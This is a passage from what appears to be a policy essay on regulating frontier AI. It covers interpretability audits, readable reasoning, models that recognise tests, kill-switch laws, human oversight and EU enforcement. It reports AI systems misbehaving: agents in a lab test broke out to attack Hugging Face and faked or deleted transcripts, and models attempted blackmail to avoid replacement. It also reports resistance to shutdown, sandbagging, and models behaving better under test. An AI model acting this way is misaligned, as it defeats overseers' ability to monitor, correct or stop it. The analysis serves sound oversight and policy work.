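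Suppose the auditors find 18 of 20 flaws. That is 90%, but 20 is a small sample. Auditors who find only 72% of such flaws on average would still find 18 or more out of 20 about 5% of the time. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident only that the auditors' true detection rate is at least about 72%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 99%, the auditors would have to find 299 flaws out of 299.

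The regulator mainly wants to know about flaws that nobody planted. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the real model has a serious one, and the auditors never raise false alarms. They examine the model and find nothing. The chance that it has a flaw anyway is:

(0.2 × chance of missing it) ÷ (0.2 × chance of missing it + 0.8)

| Chance that the auditors would find an unplanted flaw | Chance that the model has one after a clean result |
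|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 72% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 18% |

If the auditors find unplanted flaws as easily as planted ones, a clean result is very reassuring. If they find only 10% of unplanted flaws, a clean result gives the regulator almost no information. The regulator can't work out which case applies from the auditors' success with planted flaws, because those aren't a random sample of the flaws that training produces. People can plant only flaws they have thought of and know how to create.

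Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise in the main training. Shone and Dunlap's auditing method compares each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. For flaws from the main training, no clean original exists. A developer has earlier versions of its model, but each round of training changes many things at once.

A company could game the exercise by training its auditors on a known collection of flaws, so the regulator would need an independent team that kept inventing new ones. The regulator should also test whether repairs work. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This would be a problem for the Sanders-Casar plan to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

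Of the possible standards, this one probably gives companies the strongest incentive to innovate. It produces a score and lets companies choose their own methods, so a specialist such as Goodfire can prove that its tools outperform a rival's. The score is more useful for ranking methods than for certifying that a model is safe.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2025 position paper by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues at the Hebrew University, argues that passing today's tests isn't enough because a safety test needs a causal theory connecting its result to later cases. For example, because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Theories about how the body absorbs drugs similarly help researchers choose whom to include in a clinical trial.

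No comparable theory connects a model's response to one prompt with its response to another. The paper imagines a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. Every dangerous request on the list happens to contain the word "help", so the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. It would then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked for them without saying "help". A longer list might contain a subtler coincidence, and developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will tend to exploit such coincidences. The paper says mathematical proof isn't a practical alternative because even proving that a model always starts sentences with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution.

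The argument is strong for rare failures and unfamiliar situations, but the claim that regulators can't be certain of a model's behaviour "to any extent" goes too far. If a regulator draws 3,000 conversations at random from real use and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. It doesn't need to know how the model works, just as a drug trial can succeed before anyone knows why the drug works. But the result holds only while people use the model in the same way. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, the regulator would need about 3 million conversations without a failure, and even at that rate a model with a billion users could still fail many times a day.

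A regulator could test directly for the missing theory by writing new scenarios and making the developer predict what its model will do in each. Raw accuracy would be misleading. If the model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 scenarios, a developer that always predicts good behaviour is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 failures. The regulator should score those 20 cases separately. It should also compare the developer's predictions with those of someone who has only read the model's past answers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends comparing interpretability with simpler methods, and reports that careful prompting and further training are often better at steering models.

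Passing a prediction test would show that the developer can anticipate its model's behaviour in the kinds of situation the regulator thought of. The developer could cheat by running the model on thousands of similar scenarios beforehand and copying the results. To prevent this, the regulator could ask the developer to predict how the next round of training will change the model, since nobody can run a model that doesn't exist yet. Lindsey gives this kind of forecasting as one reason Anthropic needs interpretability.

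### Keeping reasoning readable

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed the value of written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts OpenAI's conclusion that its system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't run the main model involved, and Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined its internal activity.

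The transcripts were useful but not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read them, and researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful, small-scale fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better fakes that it had missed.

Written reasoning also seems to be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could lose this source of evidence without intending to by making its models more capable.

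A regulator could measure how much readability a model's reasoning has lost by giving a monitor records of the model's work, some of which contain misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of the cases from the model's actions alone and 90% when it can also read the reasoning. If the next model's rates are 60% and 75%, reading the reasoning helps the monitor half as much as before. The law could then require the developer to restore readability or make up the difference with a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. Companies that wanted to build models with less readable reasoning would have to invent better internal monitoring first.

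A pass would show that people can still catch the kinds of misbehaviour in the test by reading what the model writes. It wouldn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because a developer could train its model to write explanations that satisfy monitors while something else determined its actions. The regulator can check for this by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. This would catch reasoning that has no effect on the answer, but it would miss reasoning that affects the answer but is incomplete.

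This standard is probably the closest to being usable. It protects something that exists, and Anthropic and OpenAI already compare their models in related ways. It could still mean giving up efficiency if the most efficient future designs do most of their reasoning without words.

### Models that recognise tests

All tests of behaviour rely on a model acting the same way when nobody is testing it. But a test may contain clues that it is a test, such as an artificial task or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model can learn to respond to these clues without anyone programming it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected emissions tests and lowered the cars' emissions during them.

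Suppose a model would misbehave 10% of the time in certain situations, but it recognises 80% of the tests of those situations and behaves perfectly in them. The regulator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero, however many tests of the same kind the regulator runs. The confidence figures for the random sample of conversations don't have this problem if the sample comes from ordinary use, but a regulator needs to detect catastrophic behaviour before it occurs in ordinary use.

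Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges this limitation, listing the possibility that the company's models recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Developers can make tests more realistic, but more capable models may get better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

Henry argues that reading a model's internal activity is a way round the problem, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Researchers might also find internal signs that a model has recognised a test, so they would at least know which results to distrust. This advantage could disappear if a developer trained its model until the internal detector stopped raising alarms, since the training might teach the model to evade the detector rather than stop misbehaving. A regulator would need some detectors that developers never used in training.

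### Principles before detailed rules

Amodei's 2025 objection that nobody knew what a law should require applies most strongly to detailed rules. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and independent experts would closely supervise how each developer applied them, while the government quickly built its own expertise. More detailed rules would follow as knowledge improved, though some requirements could be specific from the start.

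One argument for starting with principles and adding detailed rules later is that safety practices are still new and developers are best placed to improve them. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and encourage companies to do only what the rules list. A principle would also have let companies move on from sparse autoencoders as opinion about neurons changed.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators have limited expertise and information but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption is the most doubtful for interpretability. In its report, Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed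 to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct assessments. The argument is careful, but it contains no single number that an outsider can check.

METR reviewed the argument under terms that show how weak outside checking can be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report, and that Anthropic could have redacted their review or prevented its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect better terms in future. A regulator that applied principles would need at least the power to run its own tests and publish the results.

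It would also have to be willing to reject every argument that developers could currently make. If "adequate understanding" comes to mean whatever the leading companies already do, the principle spreads existing practice without forcing the development of anything new.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses of AI instead of judging models. They would require human approval wherever a failure would be too serious, and warning labels, like those on cigarettes, elsewhere. This is practical for medical devices and games. But it would have done little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were part of a company's internal evaluation and were not serving customers. The proposal also removes most of the pressure on developers to understand their models, unless they could avoid the human approval requirement by showing that they understood them.

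### Whether a requirement could create the measure

Supporters of a mandate can reply that measures often appear because somebody needs them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives this reply some support by arguing that interpretability research mainly lacks agreed criteria for success, not new methods. In the rest of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks, and researchers moved on to harder benchmarks as they solved the easy ones. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can publish without showing that their findings have a practical use.

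The paper proposes criteria that a regulator could adopt. If researchers attribute a behaviour to certain components, changing those components should change the behaviour in the predicted way and leave unrelated abilities intact. The explanation should also hold for other inputs and, ideally, other models. These criteria test claims about mechanisms researchers have found, but they can't establish that no dangerous mechanism remains. The paper calls this verification problem largely unsolved.

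A recent safety target at Anthropic shows how a deadline can help. The company's bug bounty pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, a system that could do this at least as well as all the bounty's participants. It called the task "a research problem" and was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The company had to develop both the system and a way of assessing it.

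But Anthropic chose the target itself, already had a technical approach in mind and judged its own success. It could also measure that success by counting what the outsiders found. With a frontier model, nobody can supply a complete list of hidden flaws to compare with an auditor's findings.

Even without that list, a government could require every frontier developer to enter the same planted-flaw and prediction exercises each year, and publish the scores without setting a minimum. Developers would then have to compete on their scores instead of their own descriptions of their research. The government could add a minimum score once the exercises had correctly identified some flaws that nobody planted, which would be the first good evidence that the scores mean anything outside the test.

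## What shutdown and oversight rules demand

A government can check whether a developer can switch off its model, even if it can't measure how well the developer understands the model. This makes shutdown rules easier to write than rules about understanding. Much of what shutdown rules require is ordinary engineering, but fully guaranteeing control would need methods that nobody has.

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which contained a shutdown clause. The federal AI Kill Switch Act followed on 23 July 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, Newsom told state agencies to consider an emergency shutoff for frontier models, an idea from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee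 and stop them.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must be able to do | Which copies | How fast | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of the largest models, and companies that rent out large computing clusters | Stop training the model and stop running it | Those the developer controls, including modified versions | "Promptly" | A written protocol and a yearly outside audit |
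| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced in 2026) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from models that took over $100 million of computing power to develop | Stop the model, or cut off all users or particular ones | Those the company runs | No fixed time | Government checks after an emergency order |
| California's recommendations (November 2026) | AI developers | Obey a state order to shut a model down | Models the state considers dangerous | Immediately | Independent testing |
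| Article 14 (from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring) | Makers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them | Understand, override and stop the system | Each system in use | No fixed time | Documents and an assessment, usually by the maker |

### Switching off what the developer controls

SB 1047 required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model above the bill's size threshold. They also had to write down when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Early drafts alarmed open-source developers, who can't switch off models that other people have downloaded. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, then limited the clause to models under the developer's control.

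The technology industry group NetChoice, in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*, objected that the bill relied on hypothetical scenarios and underdeveloped standards. The complaint was reasonable for some of the bill's other duties but weak for shutdown, because companies already knew how to stop their own servers.

In June 2026, Anthropic was able to withdraw a frontier model worldwide, but not from foreign nationals alone. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way round the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch'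 under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the order later that month.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, as well as the whole model. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider requiring a range of responses, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026) describes the bill as establishing this graduated framework, but the bill's text lets the department decide whether to require it.

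The department could order a shutdown once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Some covered incidents involve serious harm, such as unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. Others involve no harm, such as a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, loosening its own safety restrictions without permission, or concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system.

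A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's parameters and activity records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, roughly nine times the maximum fine. For a company that only just met the bill's $500 million threshold, the same fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. The bill would also let the government ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry the largest companies more than the fine.

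The bill is weakest on preparation for an emergency. Companies would have to maintain a shutdown capability, but the bill doesn't require them to test it. The department might add a testing requirement in its rules. A company that found a technical defect would have 30 days to fix it before it counted as a violation.

The sponsors say the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the problem with Anthropic's models, but it fits neither case well. The bill doesn't count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as a covered incident, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but OpenAI could dispute that. In Anthropic's case, researchers had found a way for users to get round a safeguard.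 The model hadn't caused mass harm or escaped anyone's control, so it isn't clear that the department could have ordered a shutdown.

### California's second attempt

In his September order, Newsom asked whether the law should require an independently testable shutoff, which would address the lack of testing in the federal bill. He also asked about placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and making companies report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who helped propose regulatory markets, among the project's advisers.

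Newsom's recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

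The proposal for "verified risk-containment protocols" comes closest to technology forcing. Existing methods would be enough if a verifier only had to confirm that a company had a protocol and followed it. But if the company had to show that a capable agent couldn't break out of its test environment, the events of 2026 suggest that some developers would have to invent better containment.

### One shutdown order, step by step

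Kill switches can operate at many levels, from a single chip or account to a whole data centre or network, and different organisations control different levels. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises officials to identify the least disruptive action that would stop an incident and who can take it.

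Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model in four data centres, two of which belong to a cloud company. Customers' agents use the model over the internet. The developer has also published the parameters of a smaller version, which people have downloaded 50,000 times. One morning, some agents disable the software that monitors them and start attacking other companies' computers. An order under the federal bill might then go like this:

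1. Investigators trace the attack. The victims may see only internet addresses, so someone has to connect these to a customer's account and then to the model.
2. The department decides what to order. If only one customer's agents are involved, suspending that account may be enough. If officials can't rule out others, they may order a full shutdown.
3. The developer saves the parameters and activity records. If staff cut the power first, they could lose evidence, corrupt data or leave other processes running.
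4. The developer blocks access to the model. Each agent is a program on a customer's computer that asks the model what to do next, so it can no longer get new instructions from that model. But commands it has already started may continue. Some agent software also switches automatically to another company's model, which could then resume the task from the agent's notes.
5. Engineers stop the copies in all four data centres. If the agents have locked the developer out of its account with the cloud company, the cloud company has to do this. Engineers also have to stop internal research agents and training runs, which customers never see.
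6. Hospitals and other essential users move to a backup. If they move to an earlier version of the model, it may have the same fault.
7. The developer stops offering the smaller version and asks other websites to remove it. It can't reach the 50,000 copies that people have already downloaded.
8. Officials check the data centres. They can confirm that all 10,000 listed copies have stopped, but not that no unlisted copy exists.

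Existing engineering can block access and stop the servers, perhaps within minutes. Tracing the attack and deciding what order to issue could take much longer. If 700 agents each take one action every two seconds, they will take 42,000 actions in two minutes and about 7.6 million in six hours. A company that can act on its own alarms will therefore usually do more good than a government order that arrives later.

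A kill switch is also useless until somebody notices a problem. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its system for monitoring their reasoning wasn't running. A rule requiring this monitoring would have helped more than one requiring a switch.

### Who gives the order, and when

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, Lawfare, 2026) argues that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off, and what justifies it.

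The federal bill settles the first question fairly well. Homeland Security decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the company carries out the order. Lieu argued when introducing the bill that the government needs "clear authority and process", and his office pointed out that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Alan Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, had criticised the June order on similar grounds, arguing, according to Small Wars Journal, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The sponsors therefore have a good reply to opponents of any shutdown law, since officials have already shown that they will improvise without one. But if California adopts its own shutdown power, a company could receive conflicting orders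 from two governments.

The bill is less clear about what an order would shut off. It covers AI systems that a company runs or sells access to, but doesn't specify how to treat modified versions, several models built from the same original, or a customer's product that combines models from different companies. When the department updates the definitions, the bill requires it to consider how developers make parameters available. In an August interview, Lieu described the threat as coming from "advanced closed-weight models", which people can't download (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That may be true of the recent attacks, but it leaves out downloaded copies of open-weight models, which are the hardest to shut off.

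The third question ties the bill most closely to interpretability. To find that a model concealed an intention, or pursued a goal its developer didn't intend, officials would need to know something about its aims. Written reasoning or a clear series of actions would sometimes be good evidence, but it would often be hard to tell concealment from an ordinary mistake. The definition could therefore cover many minor failures, or very few if officials demanded firm proof.

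A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. As with negligence, this can reward a company for not looking for incidents, so the law would do more to encourage research if it also required companies to look for them.

Other critics think a switch would create new dangers. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen dismiss the idea of an AI system locking out its controllers as science fiction. The sponsors reply that the danger is no longer theoretical. The Hugging Face attack supports their claim, though it did far less damage than the article's scenario of disabled air traffic control. Another opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure.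 The Clipper Chip was a US government encryption device of the 1990s that would have let officials decode private messages.

An attacker who gained control of a shutdown switch could do harm if hospitals and power companies depended on the model. But the comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak, because the bill wouldn't give officials their own key. Companies can already stop their models, so an attacker has a target with or without the law. The risk would grow if regulators required a single remote command that worked everywhere, which is a good reason not to require one.

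Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that good shutdown controls would let developers deploy agents sooner and win customers. If he is right, the rule would cost companies little, but it would also change less, because they would already have a commercial reason to build those controls.

### Copies out of reach and models that resist

A frontier model has no single off switch because it runs across many computers, Axios explains in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Engineers can deal with that by keeping good inventories and practising shutdowns. But according to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

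A developer cannot control copies of a model that others have downloaded, even if the model does nothing to evade control. The developer could train a shutoff into the model before releasing it, but anyone who has the parameters can change them. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a training method whose safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then found that small changes to that further training could defeat the safeguards.

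Governments could also control the chips that models run on. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, described in 2024 how advanced chips could require a renewable licence to keep working. A government could then let a licence expire to stop a model on a computer it had never located. This would take new hardware and wouldn't affect chips already in use. A law that required control over every copy would therefore either force the invention of new technology or lead developers to stop publishing parameters, which is much easier.

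A model's resistance matters most when it can change passwords, copy itself elsewhere, or hide conduct that would lead people to stop it. Researchers have measured resistance mostly in artificial settings. In Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues' experiments with maths problems, models resisted more when told they would never run again. They were also less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to do so came in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. A reliable safeguard shouldn't depend on how an instruction is worded or where it appears.

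In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models in a fictional company where each model could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The scenario left the models few other ways to protect their position, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test, it tried blackmail in 55% of the trials where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded it was a test.

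These models are now more than a year old, and the figures are weak evidence of the rate in their successors, but they show why a shutdown test of the model itself is hard to interpret. None of the four texts requires developers to show that a model would accept correction outside such a test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists assessing the risk of losing control as a research priority.

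### Whether human overseers catch errors

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

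Lawmakers knew that this could fail. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

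Experts do better than novices, but they also make this mistake. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
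| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

An overseer can also make a good system worse. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. An overseer who catches 45% of the errors removes 9, but if they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 980 correct decisions, they add about 20, and the total rises to about 31. The review may still be worthwhile if it catches the most serious errors.

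A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human oversight may therefore become less effective at catching errors as systems improve, unless people get better tools.

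Such tools are possible. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in written summaries when a model suggested criticisms. A regulator could encourage this research by planting errors in a system's output and requiring overseers to catch a minimum share of them without reversing more than a set share of correct decisions. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which could support such a test. But the article sets no minimum, and for most uses the maker judges its own compliance, so a company could meet the requirement with a trained employee, a set of instructions and a stop button.

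### How a shutdown rule could force invention

As written, SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act require companies to prepare for a shutdown by tracking copies of their models, practising cutting off access and deciding in advance who could order a shutdown. These preparations are useful, and the June order suggests that even Anthropic lacked some of them. But a well-organised company could comply without making its model any less likely to resist shutdown.

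A more demanding test could build on AI control research, which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2023. They tested safeguards by assuming that a model was trying to defeat them. A regulator could have the developer set up an isolated replica of its network, give a copy of the model its normal access, and instruct it to keep itself running. Staff would then try to shut it down and record how many minutes that took and how many copies survived.

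This would be a performance standard. The developer might meet it by giving the model less access, keeping the shutdown controls on separate machines, or inventing better monitoring. The test would become harder to pass as models improved, without anyone rewriting the law. It wouldn't require a theory of the model's aims, just as steamboat inspectors could test boilers without a theory of explosions.

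The test is itself dangerous, since agents have already escaped from environments that developers believed were isolated. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability during the test. Regulators could reduce that problem by having human experts attack the same network, but at some point the model may find methods that the experts don't.

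## Whether governments would hold firm

A demanding test of shutdown or understanding changes a developer's research only if the developer expects the government to enforce it. A company that cares only about money will comply when

probability of enforcement × loss from not complying > cost of complying

Suppose complying requires the $230 million of research from the earlier example, and a company that doesn't comply would lose $1 billion in fines and sales if the government enforces the rule. The company should comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 23%. If it puts the chance at 50%, its expected loss from not complying is $500 million, so it does the research.

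Now suppose the company expects a 60% chance that lawmakers will postpone the rule until it no longer matters for this product. Enforcement is possible only in the other 40% of cases, so the overall probability of enforcement falls to 20% and the expected loss to $200 million. The company drops the research, even though the rule, the fine and the science are the same.

A harsher penalty can make up for some doubt about whether it will be enforced. In this example, a loss of $1.2 billion would be enough. But governments hesitate to ruin major companies, so beyond some point a harsher penalty makes enforcement less likely.

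Developers can also cause a postponement by expecting one and not doing the research. If none of them does it, the government must eventually either postpone the rule or close the industry, and it will probably postpone. If one developer complies, the government can enforce the rule while customers buy from that developer. General Motors' catalytic converters similarly weakened its rivals' case for easier exhaust limits.

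Compliance also has to reduce a company's risk of punishment. If nobody has defined compliance, a company could be punished whatever it does, so it has less reason to spend money on complying.

### Europe's postponed rules

A company that follows the AI Act's official technical standards can presume that it complies with the matching legal requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to produce the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU then amended the Act, partly because the standards were missing, according to the amendment. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first standard, on quality management,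 appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

The delay was defensible, since companies couldn't know what inspectors would accept. But it applied equally to companies that had prepared and companies that had done nothing. Banks welcomed it (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. If the standards still aren't ready in late 2027, a company could reasonably expect another postponement.

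National governments are late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU did not postpone enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Makers of the most advanced models must address several risks, including loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

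The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that expected to lose more than this by delaying a release would rather pay a single fine than wait, even if the fine were certain. The EU can also block access to its market, which is a more serious threat.

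The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agent breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the law. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first requests, the Office asked, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

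In November the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents had happened and how they had changed their safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is close to asking about interpretability, and the Commission could ask it without any agreed measure of how well a model is understood.

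Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A European Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts appear in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission is using its powers, but slowly. Five months after the July breaches, it hadn't opened a formal case, and Anthropic had already moved from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

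Governments can already show whether they would hold firm in an easier case, since penalising a company for a missing report doesn't require a theory of neural networks. Soares says that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

Stuart Russell and other supporters of an open letter to EU leaders ask the Commission to be ready to use every measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

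### Whether the Act covers research

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong legal defence, because their breaches happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service. Google reported a similar incident in September, saying that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

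Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. On that view, the Act may never cover a model that doesn't reach customers, however much damage it does. The Commission answers that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. But that doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model its maker never intends to sell.

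Apollo Research argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before an AI system is put into service, such as planning and experiments, and that a company can put a system into service by using it internally. An agent that writes a company's code every day would then be in service, while one in a laboratory trial would not. Apollo acknowledges that this is less certain for general-purpose models than for systems built on them.

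The distinction matters for the Hugging Face attack because, according to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) notes this in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies can't assume in-house models are exempt. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

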